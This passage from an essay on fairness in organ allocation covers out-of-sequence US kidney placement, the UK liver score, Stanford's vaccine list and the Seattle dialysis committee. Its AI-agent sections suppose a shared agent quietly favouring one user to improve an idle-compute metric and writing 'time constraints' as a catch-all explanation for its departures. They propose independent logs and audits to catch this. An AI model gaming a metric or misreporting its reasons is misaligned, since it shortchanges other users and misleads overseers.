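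If the defence is right, the organs allocated outside the normal process should mostly be poor ones. The Times found that 37% of the kidneys allocated this way in 2024 had above-average quality scores. Those scores are crude, though, and a kidney with a good score can still have a problem that deters surgeons from using it.

Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, avoided this problem by comparing two kidneys from the same donor, one placed through the normal list and the other outside it. Both kidneys share the donor's age, medical history and cause of death, so the donor's condition can't easily explain why only one was placed through the list. They found 4,313 such pairs between 2020 and 2024. The table gives medians for the first three rows and for years on dialysis.

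| | Kidney placed in order | Other kidney, placed out of order |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's position on the list | 9 | 462 |
| Hours in cold storage | 19.4 | 24.1 |
| Nautical miles travelled | 122 | 164 |
| Recipients who had not yet needed dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Years on dialysis, for the others | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Recipients with private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Black recipients | 40.3% | 32.4% |

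Recipient survival and kidney survival did not differ significantly between the first and second kidneys, with or without adjustment for differences between the recipients. Recipients of the second kidneys had typically spent much less time on dialysis, and more of them had private insurance.

Organisations also began bypassing the list much earlier. The first bypass code for these second kidneys typically appeared at position 393 in 2020, but at position 28 in 2024, after offers to about ten hospitals. Researchers commonly call a kidney hard to place only after position 100, and in 2024 at least three-quarters of these second kidneys left the normal process before that point.

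If an organisation really was trying to save a kidney that most hospitals would refuse, however, the obvious hospital to call would be the one that had just accepted the donor's other kidney. Only 14.8% of the second kidneys went to that hospital in 2024. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a surgeon might not want to take the same risk twice, but that can hardly explain all the other cases.

The comparison is imperfect because one kidney of a pair can have damage or awkward blood vessels that the national data don't record. Right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and can be harder to implant, made up 58% of the kidneys placed out of order, so differences between the two kidneys probably did matter in some cases. But those differences can't explain why the number of these second kidneys rose from 97 in 2020 to 1,698 in 2024, because kidneys' anatomy didn't change in that time. The extra hours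 in storage are also weaker evidence of inefficiency than they look, since whichever kidney is placed second will usually have been stored longer.

The study also counted every kidney that an organisation placed out of order, whether or not the other kidney from the same donor went through the list. There were 328 in 2020 and 4,595 in 2024, or 22.6% of that year's kidney transplants from deceased donors.

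A smaller University of Wisconsin study, *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation* (Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues, 2026), followed 498 kidney recipients at one hospital, 89 of whom had received a kidney out of sequence. The out-of-sequence kidneys had nearly the same average quality score as the others, although they had spent longer in storage and came from donors with somewhat worse kidney function. After four years, 91.3% of the out-of-sequence recipients and 88.7% of the others were alive. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the study is too small to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction.

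At Wisconsin, the out-of-sequence recipients had waited 996 days on average, compared with 1,399 for the others. 10% had antibodies that ruled out more than a fifth of donors, compared with 21% of the others. Unlike the national study, this one found no difference by race. The hospital says it was trying to match kidneys that needed a quick decision with patients who were likely to do well. That is sensible for each kidney, but it gives fewer chances to people like Marcus, who most need the rare good match. The records didn't include the reason any of the 89 kidneys had left the normal process, so the study can't test whether skipping patients was necessary.

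### Did skipping save organs?

According to OPTN's page on the practice, the share of organs going unused rose as skipping rose. This counts against the defence but doesn't refute it, because organisations were also recovering more difficult organs.

Suppose that in one year there are 900 ordinary kidneys, of which 15% go unused, and 100 difficult ones, of which half go unused. Then 185 of the 1,000 kidneys go unused, or 18.5%. A few years later there are still 900 ordinary kidneys but 400 difficult ones, and skipping patients cuts the share of difficult kidneys that go unused from 50% to 40%. Now 295 of 1,300 go unused, or 22.7%. The overall rate has risen even though skipping patients saved 40 kidneys.

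Better records might have shown whether skipping patients reduced waste. But employees at several organisations told the Times that they logged an open offer only if the hospital used the organ, which hid the failures and made the practice look more effective. Others always gave "time constraints" as the reason for skipping patients, even when it was false. An unreleased report that the network had requested from doctors and researchers found no evidence that skipping reduced waste.

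In 2025, organisations began to skip fewer patients. If skipping had been saving many kidneys, the discard rate should have risen, but it fell that year, according to the Kidney Transplant Collaborative (2026), a non-profit group. Deceased donation also fell in 2025, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) linked to signs of public mistrust, so there may have been fewer difficult kidneys to place. The 2025 figures count against the prediction that following the list would waste more kidneys, but they don't prove that skipping never saves one.

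### The government's reply

Section 121.7(f) of the federal regulation that governs the network makes an exception for organs that would otherwise be wasted, and defenders of skipping patients relied on it. Government lawyers answered that the exception covers a transplant hospital that already has an organ and finds that the intended patient can't use it. The hospital may then give the organ to another suitable patient, but only if it would otherwise be lost. HRSA (2025) told the network in June 2025 that the section does not let procurement organisations make out-of-sequence offers.

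Marcus's case shows how narrow that exception is. The Illinois hospital had a kidney that its intended patient couldn't use. But the kidney would stay usable for many more hours, and a surgeon in Michigan was requesting it for the patient at the top of the list, so it was in no danger of being wasted.

In November 2024, HRSA (2024) asked the network which of its out-of-sequence cases had broken the law or its own policies. On February 21, 2025, HRSA (2025) reported "potentially widespread non-compliance" and ordered a detailed plan by March 31. It wanted the network to define what counts as an offer, prohibit offers made in batches, and audit a bypass code that means "other". The network had no standard definition of out-of-sequence allocation, so it proposed to start by agreeing on one. It estimated that revising the codes and training people to use them would take 14 to 19 months from the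 government's approval.

HRSA's *Modernization in Action* explains that the agency also stopped all new work on composite scores so that the network could first deal with known problems in its existing policies. While the pause lasts, other organs keep the rigid borders that the composite score removed for lungs, but a better ranking does little good if organisations can ignore it.

In August 2025 the government launched a public dashboard of out-of-sequence allocations, which showed a rate of 15.2% for that June, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. HRSA then began producing a compliance report on each of the 55 procurement organisations. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) describes these reports as a way to find outliers.

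HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* uses an invented organisation to show what the monthly reports check. The organisation placed 856 organs in a year, 156 of them out of sequence. One hospital received 2.7% of all its organs but 6.4% of the out-of-sequence ones. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the hospital accepting organs that others refuse, but an inspector would still have reason to investigate. The report lists nearby hospitals' acceptance rates to help the inspector check whether that is the reason.

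### What happened to the rate

The New York Times reported in January 2026 that the rate of skipping had fallen by about half. OPTN's summary of its April 2026 board meeting confirms a fall since 2025 but gives no figure. In February, patient groups led by the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) objected to the emergency change in the lung score, arguing in part that the problem had largely resolved itself for lungs.

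Most of the planned rules were still drafts when the rate fell, so closer scrutiny probably caused most of the drop. The organisations could evidently follow the list more often than they had been.

However, bypasses may have fallen less than the official count suggests. The count relies on bypass codes, and Yu and colleagues describe a kind of open offer that leaves no code. The hospital enters refusals for its higher-ranked patients until it reaches the one it wants, so the transplant appears to follow the list. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation* also concludes that irregular coding hides some departures. An organisation under pressure to report fewer bypasses has a reason to use such methods more. Nobody has shown that this happened in 2025, but auditors should compare both refusals and bypasses before and after the dashboard.

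The network's longer-term answer is a separate route for kidneys that really are hard to place. According to OPTN, the January 2026 proposal sets criteria for which kidneys qualify and time limits for decisions. Several hospitals could assess a kidney at once. If five hospitals each needed an hour, this would cut the wait from up to five hours to one. The kidney would still go to the highest-ranked patient whose hospital accepts it.

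New York City's organ procurement organisation already did something similar. After a kidney had been outside the body for five hours, it asked hospitals to name their highest-ranked patient for whom they would accept it, and the kidney went to the highest-ranked of those patients. But according to its workers, it asked only favoured hospitals, so patients elsewhere lost their chance at the kidney without their doctors hearing about it.

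By April 2026 the network had also drafted a definition that requires every offer to go through its electronic system. Until then it had consistently tracked only the organs that surgeons transplanted. A record of failed offers would let researchers check whether fast placement saves organs. Parts of the plan were still in development or on hold, some because they depend on new computer systems.

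### Shortcuts in a shared agent's queue

An AI agent could develop the same habit without anyone intending it. Suppose an hour of compute becomes free at two in the morning, and the first person in the queue hasn't uploaded their data. The agent sensibly tries the next person. One colleague, Priya, always has her files ready, so after a few such nights the agent starts giving her the free hour without trying anyone else. If the company judges the agent by how little compute sits idle, its score improves, while the other users see only that their jobs are slow.

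The company can catch this by comparing what the agent delivered with the order it was supposed to follow. For each free slot, the system should record who was at the top of the queue, who got the slot and why. The company can then calculate how often the agent departed from the order, and who gained. If Priya gets 10% of all slots but 40% of the out-of-order ones, someone should find out why. The record should include the offers that failed, or it will have the same gap as the transplant data.

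The agent shouldn't be the only source for that record. An agent that explains its own departures may write "time constraints" every time, as some procurement workers did, and its explanation may be wrong even if it isn't trying to mislead. The system that runs the jobs can log their order automatically. A catch-all reason such as "other" needs a limit, or it will soon account for much of the list.

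Banning shortcuts would waste compute, so the agent needs a rule for them before the first busy night. For example, if a slot would otherwise stay empty for ten minutes, the agent could message the next five people at once and give it to the highest-ranked one who is ready. That keeps most of the speed and doesn't favour Priya for being the first person the agent thought of. The ten-minute threshold should change only when the people who share the agent agree to it. In St. Louis, the organisation that cut a 12-hour limit to six hours was the one that benefited from the change.

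People will also ask for exceptions in advance, and some will deserve them. A colleague may submit a job late because they were on sick leave, and a rule based on submission times would not account for that. Someone other than the agent and the colleague should decide, and write down the reason in terms that apply to anyone. If the next person returning from sick leave has to make the same appeal, the rule needs changing. If people with exceptions keep finishing well before their deadlines while others miss theirs, the exceptions are too generous, as they were for liver cancer patients awaiting transplants.

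## What allocation systems disclose and to whom

Allocation systems can disclose four things, which are useful to different people. Someone asking for an exception needs to know the rule and what the system has recorded about them, while a regulator looking for skipped patients needs figures on thousands of decisions.

| What the system discloses | In liver transplantation | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
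| The rule | The formula, what it predicts and when it changes | Anyone who may one day depend on it |
| The data behind the rule | The patient records used to build the formula | Researchers who can test its predictions |
| The reason for one decision | A patient's own test results, score and offers | That patient and their doctor |
| The pattern of outcomes | Waits, transplants and deaths by age, illness or hospital | Regulators, patient groups and the system's managers |

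### How the UK liver score predicts benefit

NHS Blood and Transplant, which allocates organs in the UK, has offered livers from brain-dead donors to named patients across the country since March 2018. Before that, regions had their own systems, which gave priority to the sickest. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that the service considered three goals. It could have favoured the patients in most danger or those who would live longest afterwards, but it chose those who would gain the most life from the transplant. The computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each compatible adult:

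Score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer of a liver. The score depends on 28 facts about the donor and the patient, so the ranking of patients changes with every liver. About half of donated livers come from people whose hearts had stopped, but doctors at the nearest transplant centre decide who gets those.

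The five-year limit can reverse the order of two patients. Suppose a 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and 35 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live one year without it and 12 years with it. The younger patient gains 32 years and the older one 11. But counting only the first five years, the younger patient gains two years and the older one four, so the older patient gets the liver.

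Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score's developers chose to predict survival over five years because longer records weren't readily available. They point out that about 85% of recipients survive for five years, so the predicted survival with a transplant is close to 4.5 years for most groups of patients. The score therefore depends almost entirely on how soon someone would die without a transplant, even though the main argument for introducing it was that it would count survival afterwards.

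Researchers measured the effect by calculating the score for patients assessed in Edinburgh. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, quotes their study.

| Median prediction | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

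The two age groups were equally sick by the usual blood-test scores. Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer before they were sick enough to join the waiting list.

The five-year limit is only one cause. If older people with the same blood tests die sooner, a rule that puts the sickest first should also favour them, and death rates on the waiting list did even out between age groups under the new scheme. But the limit leaves out the decades that younger patients stand to gain, which are their main argument for priority. A service may reasonably rank patients only by the danger they are in, but then it shouldn't tell them that it ranks them by benefit.

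The predictions of survival without a transplant are also unreliable. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a paper on updating the score, explains that few patients are still waiting after two years, so there was little evidence about years three to five. The sickest patients also tended to get transplants and drop out of the data as their risk of dying rose, which makes survival without a transplant look better than it is. The statisticians tried to correct for this by giving extra weight to similar patients who were still waiting. The original formula also treated new patients without cancer as if they had joined the list in 2006. Someone who saw only the list of 28 inputs would not have known any of this.

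### How patients and researchers found the problem

A patient group warned the service in 2015 that a five-year limit would understate what younger people gain. The service had disclosed enough of the rule for outsiders to find the flaw three years before launch, but it kept the limit.

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who needed a liver, found out about the score by accident. The Financial Times told her story in November 2023, and Narayanan and colleagues recount it. Her liver doctors lacked basic knowledge of the score, and when she asked the health service for an explanation, it repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She also learned that no doctor could override the score and that she couldn't appeal. She eventually found a web calculator, built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison, that let her enter a patient's details and see the result without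 having to follow the statistics. She saw how strongly the score favoured older patients.

Harrison also helped to expose a second fault. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) reported in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* that the score predicted patients would survive longer without a transplant if they had cancer. The service had built one model from 3,859 patients without cancer and another from 660 patients with it. The fault appeared only when researchers put the same patient through both models. For most of the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely got a liver through the score.

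The service had found through its own monitoring that cancer patients were receiving few offers, and in November 2019 its liver advisers agreed to set up a group to consider updating the score. Managers had the outcome figures they needed, but the update did not take effect until October 2022, almost three years later.

Narayanan and colleagues argue that the service told the public about the wrong part of the formula. The service listed the inputs prominently but explained much less about what the formula predicted. A patient who knows that age is an input still can't tell whether being young helps or hurts.

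### What the transplant service replied and changed

Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The service said it was incorrect that people under 40 couldn't get a liver through the score. Over three years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received one that way, and another 285 by other routes.

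Those figures disprove the claim that it was impossible, but they don't show that young adults had a fair chance. To judge that, we would need to know how many were waiting and how often older patients with similar illness succeeded. Fewer than a third of these transplants were allocated through the score. TechInformed cites BBC figures showing that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than people over 60.

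The scheme's overall results are mixed as well. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* compares patients who joined the list before and after the change. Among those who joined in each year after it, 6% to 12% died or became too ill for a transplant within a year, compared with 10% to 11% before. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saved more lives than the old one, but suspect that national sharing and better risk estimates explain the improvement. The review also records that an untested change entered the system in September 2019 and, for about eight days, altered the number of patients on the ranked lists. Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that the software follows it, so someone has to check that it does.

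The service began a formal review of the scheme, and in April 2025 the seven patient organisations asked for a transparent, peer-reviewed calculation that looked beyond five years. In September, PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft report, backed proposals to stop using age as an unadjusted factor, to base the score on need with quality of life included, and to let patients appeal. It also supported a tool that would let people calculate their own scores, since nobody can properly appeal a score they can't see. The charity was alarmed that changes agreed more than five years earlier were still not in place.

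In November 2025, the service's statisticians were still working out the likely effects of the review's recommendations, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). The review was complete by December, when Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, named Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford to lead on putting its recommendations into practice. Rowe was one of the researchers who had reported the cancer fault.

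The service has since changed its heart rules too, after doctors and families objected that children were waiting five times as long as adults. On December 2, 2026, it announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026).

### Stanford's first vaccine doses

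In December 2020, Stanford's hospitals used an algorithm to choose which staff would get their first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. Only seven of more than 1,300 residents were chosen, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2020). Residents are qualified doctors still in training, and many regularly treated COVID-19 patients. Stanford Health Care had promised frontline workers urgent access in its *COVID-19 Vaccine Media Kit* (2020).

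Talking Points Memo's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) quotes a chief resident's email, which said residents scored low because they were young and had no assigned "location" to enter in the calculation. Together, these two inputs put some of the most exposed doctors near the back of the line, in the same week that the hospital had asked residents to volunteer for intensive care. Both inputs sound sensible, since COVID-19 was more dangerous for older people and some parts of a hospital were riskier than others.

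Stanford could have caught this by counting the doses for each job before announcing the list. If it had drawn the first 5,000 names at random from the roughly 35,000 health workers it planned to vaccinate, about 186 would have been residents. The list had seven, which should have made someone look for the missing input.

Residents protested on December 18, the day vaccination began. A Stanford director told them, "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work" (BigDATAwire, *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu*, 2020). Stanford apologised the same day. By December 24 it had a new method that gave more weight to contact with COVID-19 (The Stanford Daily, *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*, 2020).

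Stanford corrected its formula within a week, while the argument over the UK's five-year limit has lasted more than ten years. A vaccine list is much easier to change than a national transplant system. But the residents also worked alongside each other and could count who had been left out, while liver patients are scattered around the country and each sees only their own wait.

### Offers that patients may never hear about

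When a US transplant team turns down an organ, the patient may never find out about the offer. Patients can compare hospitals in the public registry, and ABC News reports that kidney patients can now enter details such as blood type to see their chances of a transplant within five years. These tools describe centres and similar patients, but they don't show the offers a team has refused for a particular patient.

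Some patients would want to know when their hospital refuses a kidney offered for them. The American Society of Nephrology (2026), which represents kidney specialists, told the government in March that transplant teams often don't consider patients' preferences when they answer offers. Some patients would accept a lower-quality kidney to get off dialysis sooner. Hospitals also want to protect their first-year survival figures, which the society says are already above 90% at most programmes, so a hospital may refuse a kidney that would have been good for the patient. The hospital is supposed to act for the patient, but in that case it has a conflict of interest that the patient can't see.

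Telling patients about every refusal could frighten them, because many offers are for organs that no sensible surgeon would give them. UK liver patients who received any named offers between 2018 and 2025 had a median of two, but one had 34. A summary every few months would be kinder than a phone call after each refusal. It could give the number of refusals and the main reasons, and include a question about whether the patient would accept more risk for a shorter wait.

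### A change that nobody explained

Patients also need to know when a rule will change and why. The US network approved its emergency change to the lung score in November 2025. Three months later, the Lung Transplant Foundation and 17 other patient groups wrote to the network and the government because patients, caregivers and even transplant centres were asking what was happening.

In their letter of February 24, 2026, they asked whether the public would be able to comment, when the new score would take effect, why the board had overridden its own lung committee, and why the change was necessary. The committee's modelling was in its meeting notes, which the letter cites. But a patient could have read the notes and calculated a new score without learning when it would apply. The network should have answered the first two questions on the day of the vote.

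### Does a public rule invite gaming?

Publishing an allocation rule lets people work out what to fake. The surgeon at Göttingen had to know that two dialysis sessions would raise a patient's score, and heart doctors had to know which pump would give a patient a higher status.

But those doctors would have learned the rules anyway, because they entered the data and saw which patients got organs. Patients usually go through the system once and see one result, so keeping a rule secret hides it mainly from them, while insiders can still game it. The UK score is a partial counterexample, since Meredith's own doctors didn't understand it. That makes a formula harder to game, but it also keeps doctors from noticing when it has treated their patient wrongly.

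Secret rules are even harder to protect from software. If an AI agent gives priority to jobs due within some secret number of hours between 1 and 64, a user's personal agent can find the number in six tries by halving the range each time. If the AI agent calculates scores by adding up eight weighted factors and shows users their scores, eight well-chosen test requests are enough to work out all the weights.

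It is better to publish the rule and keep secret which claims an auditor will check. Designers can also remove inputs that are easy to manipulate, as US liver policy did when it removed intensive care as an input. In May 2023, the UK service stopped considering whether a liver patient without cancer was in hospital, which removed another input that could be manipulated, whether or not that was the reason for the change.

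### What an AI agent can tell its users

Suppose Maya and Tom share an agent, and Maya asks why Tom's job ran first. The agent ran it first because Tom said a client was about to leave, but he said this in confidence, so the agent can't tell Maya.

An explanation that leaves out the other client may still reveal private details about them. If the agent tells Maya that she would have gone first with a deadline before 3 p.m., she can guess that Tom's deadline was about 3 p.m. If it tells her that she scored 60 and came second, she knows that Tom scored at least 60. Averages can also reveal private details. If the average wait for their two jobs was six hours and Maya waited ten, Tom must have waited two. A transplant network has less trouble with this because a patient can't usually tell which of thousands of strangers ranked higher.

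The agent can still publish the rule, including its goal and the period over which it counts results. If the agent ranks jobs by the value they will produce before Friday, a research project that produces its value next year will keep ranking low, just as young liver patients did under the five-year limit. Users should be able to see that and object.

The agent can also show Maya everything it has recorded about her request, such as the deadline and expected length, and let her correct mistakes. Stanford's residents might have noticed that their location was blank if they had been able to check their records this way. Maya can also see her place in the queue and roughly when her job will start, although in a very small team showing only the start time may be safer. A private calculator would let her test how a different deadline would change her score without showing her anyone else's data.

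The company can publish average waits and success rates for groups large enough that individuals can't be identified, perhaps ten people or more. For smaller groups, someone with no stake in the queue could check the full record instead.

The agent that writes the explanations should have access only to the record of the user who is asking. Models sometimes reveal secrets when users press them, but this one couldn't reveal Tom's client problem to Maya because it wouldn't have access to that information. Maya would still have to accept that a reason she can't see put Tom ahead. The agent should tell her that a confidential reason affected the order, if it can do so without revealing Tom's situation, and name a person who can check the reason for her.

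## Who sets the values, and why people accept the result

Even if Maya can confirm that the agent followed its rule, she may think the rule is wrong. She will want to know who chose it and whether people like her had any say. In the 1960s, seven people in Seattle met in secret to decide which kidney patients would get a treatment that could keep them alive. Forty years later, patients, doctors, officials and data scientists spent a decade arguing, much of it in public, about who should get a donated kidney.

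### The Seattle committee

In 1960 the Seattle doctor Belding Scribner made a Teflon tube that could stay in a patient's arm, so patients could have dialysis for years. Only a handful of people could get a place. Scribner held that doctors were experts on medicine but not the only experts on ethics, so the county medical society appointed a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon to choose the patients. Alexander (1962) described their work in LIFE magazine.

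Doctors first screened out anyone medically or psychiatrically unsuitable. On their advice, the committee excluded children and people over 45. It then excluded anyone from outside Washington State, because the state's taxpayers had supported the research. These rules improved the odds for those still eligible from one in 50 to about one in four. To choose among them, the members listed factors such as income, number of dependants, education and future potential, but did not weight them.

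Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. Five patients competed for two places. The banker suggested dropping a housewife from Walla Walla because her family couldn't afford to move to Seattle for the treatment. The surgeon was impressed that a small businessman was active in his church. The labour leader argued that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than a widow with six. The committee chose the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children over a chemist and an accountant with better educations. It had no set weights for these factors, so the same facts could have produced a different result two weeks later.

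The members stayed anonymous and chose not to know the patients' names. In 1963 a man they had rejected as too old came to a meeting with his lawyer, which shook them so much that they bent the age rule and accepted him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Questions of Life and Death*. They made no such exception for anyone else over 45. Doctors and ethicists who later examined the choices found that middle-aged, middle-class white men had done best. John Darrah, the minister, said that the members had not been conscious of any bias, but that a committee with their backgrounds would naturally lean that way. A 1968 law review article argued that a nonconformist like Henry David Thoreau would have fared badly under such a system.

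Congress ended the dialysis shortage in the early 1970s by paying for everyone who needed the treatment. It couldn't buy enough kidneys for transplant, so somebody still had to choose who got them.

### Ten years of argument over kidneys

David Robinson, who studies how institutions govern software, tells the story of the American kidney rules in his book *Voices in the Code*. In the Russell Sage Foundation interview *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, he credits the Seattle committee with honesty because it treated the choice as an ethical one and brought in people who weren't doctors. The 1984 law that set up the national transplant system was less explicit about the ethics. It called for "medical criteria", which can't determine who gets a kidney when far more patients could benefit than there are kidneys.

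The network began rewriting its kidney rules in the early 2000s. Older patients were often getting young kidneys that would outlast them, while young patients got old kidneys and later needed another transplant. The first proposal ranked patients by life-years from transplant:

Years gained = expected years with a transplant − expected years on dialysis

Suppose two 50-year-olds could use the same kidney. One is otherwise healthy and would live 8 years on dialysis or 20 with a transplant. The other has diabetes and would live 5 years or 12. The healthier patient gains 12 years and the sicker one 7, so the healthier patient goes first. A 25-year-old who would gain 20 years goes ahead of both.

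The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, a body separate from the one that runs the matching system, simulated the effects and found that the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would rise from 7% to 23%, while the share going to people in their fifties would fall by about half. Hundreds of people saw those figures at a public meeting in Dallas in February 2007. Robinson describes what followed in *Voices in the Code* (Hendrix, 2023), a transcript of a panel on the book.

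Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, spoke after lunch. He ran marathons and had kept his kidneys working for decades. Under the proposal, he would have had a much better chance of a transplant if his kidneys had failed when he was young. His daughters had the same disease and would face the same penalty.

Other critics pointed out that healthier patients, who gain more years of life, are more often wealthy and white. Kidney failure is three to four times as common among Black Americans as among white Americans, partly because of poorer access to care. A rule that favoured healthier patients would have penalised people a second time for that lack of care. Supporters, many of them doctors, replied that a year of life is worth the same whoever lives it. That is a serious argument, but it covers only the total number of years, not how they are shared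 out.

Complexity was also a problem. Robinson showed a diagram of the existing rules in a talk for Data & Society, a research institute, and it covered only a quarter of them. The life-years formula would have added two forecasts per patient that few patients could have checked.

The second, simpler proposal would have given the best 20% of kidneys to the 20% of patients expected to live longest, and the rest to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Every age group would have kept roughly its old chance of a transplant. But according to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), the government objected that such open matching by age violated the Age Discrimination Act.

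The final version took effect in December 2014. It continued to match the best 20% of kidneys with the patients expected to live longest, but ranked patients for the other 80% mostly by waiting time. The forecast of who will live longest still includes age, but age is no longer the only criterion.

The new rules also counted waiting time from the start of dialysis. Suppose two people start dialysis on the same day, but one joins the list at once and the other's clinic takes three years to refer them. The first patient would have had three more years of waiting time under the old rule, but both have the same waiting time under the new one.

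Robinson gives much of the credit to the simulations and public reports. Patients can't object to a formula's effects until somebody has worked them out, and few patients have the statistical help to do that. The registry did the analysis once and shared it with everyone, in charts that people without medical training could read. It also audited the results afterwards, which is more credible than having the people who run a system audit it themselves.

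Patients, donors and their families also had a formal role, with at least a quarter of the seats on the board that approves the rules. Over the decade, many people changed their minds about what was reasonable. Robinson says people were "worn down" until they accepted an imperfect compromise, and doesn't call the outcome a consensus. Exhaustion is a poor reason to think a rule is fair, but everyone could see that the objections had changed the rule.

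### What the new rules changed

Stewart and Aeder (2015), in *The New Kidney Allocation System (KAS)*, compared the 18 months before the change with the first six months after it.

| Share of transplants that went to | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients aged 18–34 | 8.9% | 13.5% |
| Patients aged 65 or over | 22.2% | 17.0% |
| Black patients | 31.5% | 37.9% |
| White patients | 42.4% | 34.2% |
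| Patients with antibodies against 99% or more of donors | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| Patients on dialysis for at least ten years | 4.2% | 13.2% |

After the change, transplants that gave a kidney from the top fifth for quality to someone aged 50 or over fell from 10% of all transplants to 4%. The drawbacks were that more kidneys travelled outside their local area and that the share of recipients who needed dialysis in the week after surgery rose from 24.5% to 30.8%. The share of kidneys that went unused also rose, from 18.5% to 20.2%, but returned to 18.2% within a year.

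Some of the gains came from clearing a backlog. Patients with ten or more years on dialysis received 18.6% of transplants in the first month but only 8.6% in the sixth. Black patients on the active list were also only briefly more likely than white patients to get a kidney. Madhusoodanan, Schladt and colleagues (2025), in *Access to Transplant for African American and Latino Patients*, followed 290,763 people on the list between 2015 and 2023. At any given time, Black patients were 7% less likely than white patients to receive a kidney from a deceased donor, and Latino patients were 12% less likely.

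The gaps grew to 22% and 27% after adjustment for medical and social differences. One likely reason is that Black and Latino patients had more often started dialysis before they joined the list. Patients now get priority for that time, which hides part of the disadvantage in the raw figures. An audit that stopped after six months would have made it look as if the new rules had solved the problem.

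### What the debate left out

Robinson's main criticism is that arguing about an algorithm focuses attention on what the algorithm controls. For ten years people debated how to balance total benefit against equal chances, but hardly anyone mentioned that the country was divided into fixed zones and that kidneys usually went first to patients in the donor's zone. Of the factors that weren't supposed to affect a patient's chances, the zone made the most difference.

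In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued, arguing that a donor's lungs just across the border in New Jersey could go to someone less sick. The lawsuit led the network to drop the zones for lungs within days, and it removed them for kidneys in 2021. According to HRSA's *Eliminate Use of DSA and Region from Kidney Allocation*, kidney transplant rates then rose 29% overall and 38% for Black patients. Much of the overall rise probably had other causes, since removing the zones doesn't increase the supply of kidneys, but the larger rise for Black patients suggests that access became more equal.

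The new map may also have had drawbacks. *Impact of Cold Ischemia Time on Allograft Survival and Policy* reports that average storage time rose from 17 to 19.6 hours and that placements out of sequence grew from 1.5% to 13%. A slower process might have allowed time to plan for longer journeys, but the slow process had left the zones unchanged for ten years.

The debate also barely covered how patients get onto the list. Hospitals that want to protect their survival figures may turn away people who live far away or have nobody at home to look after them. Robinson heard one surgeon say, "I can't afford to be a 95% surgeon in a 97% world." Even a fair ranking doesn't help patients whom every hospital turns away, because they never enter it.

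Participation also takes time, and a sick person with two jobs is unlikely to spend a day at an airport hotel in Dallas. Robinson notes that some participatory budgeting meetings in Brazil provided childcare and food, and says the transplant network was not a particularly good model in this respect. Experts who simplify a formula so that others can discuss it also gain the power to decide what to leave out.

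### Accountability for reasonableness

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed accountability for reasonableness, a test with four conditions, in the 1990s after studying how American health plans decided what to cover. They started from the fact that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about rationing. A health plan therefore can't justify a refusal by appealing to a principle that everyone shares, but it can follow a process that people have reason to accept even when they lose.

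| Condition | What it requires | Seattle committee | Kidney redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Anyone can find out the decision and the reasons for it | Secret meetings | Published proposals and formulas |
| Relevance | The reasons are ones that fair-minded people accept as relevant to meeting health needs with limited resources | Church work, a widow's chance of remarrying | Years gained, equal chances, time on dialysis |
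| Appeals and revision | People can challenge decisions, and new evidence can change the rules | One man got in by arriving with a lawyer | Public comment and later revisions |
| Enforcement | Someone makes sure that the first three conditions hold | No outside check | A separate registry and government oversight |

The relevance condition attracts the most criticism because it excludes so little. It rules out church attendance as a reason, but both sides in Dallas gave relevant reasons, so it couldn't settle their dispute. Daniels and Sabin can reply that they never meant it to. If a principle could settle how much benefit to give up for equal chances, a fair process would be unnecessary. That is a reasonable answer, but it means a bad decision can pass the test.

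Critics also object that managers could meet all four conditions without involving any patients. Daniels and Sabin doubted that a few lay members could speak for the public, and thought public reasons mattered more. The kidney story counts against their view, because the doctors who favoured life-years had relevant reasons and were ready to publish them, but it took patients like Grawe to show what the plan would do to people with slow diseases. Some researchers want a fifth condition that would offset differences in power, so that the loudest department or richest hospital doesn't dominate.

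The enforcement condition is easy to meet on paper. The transplant network had an oversight committee, but the committee did little while procurement organisations skipped more and more patients.

### What lost trust costs

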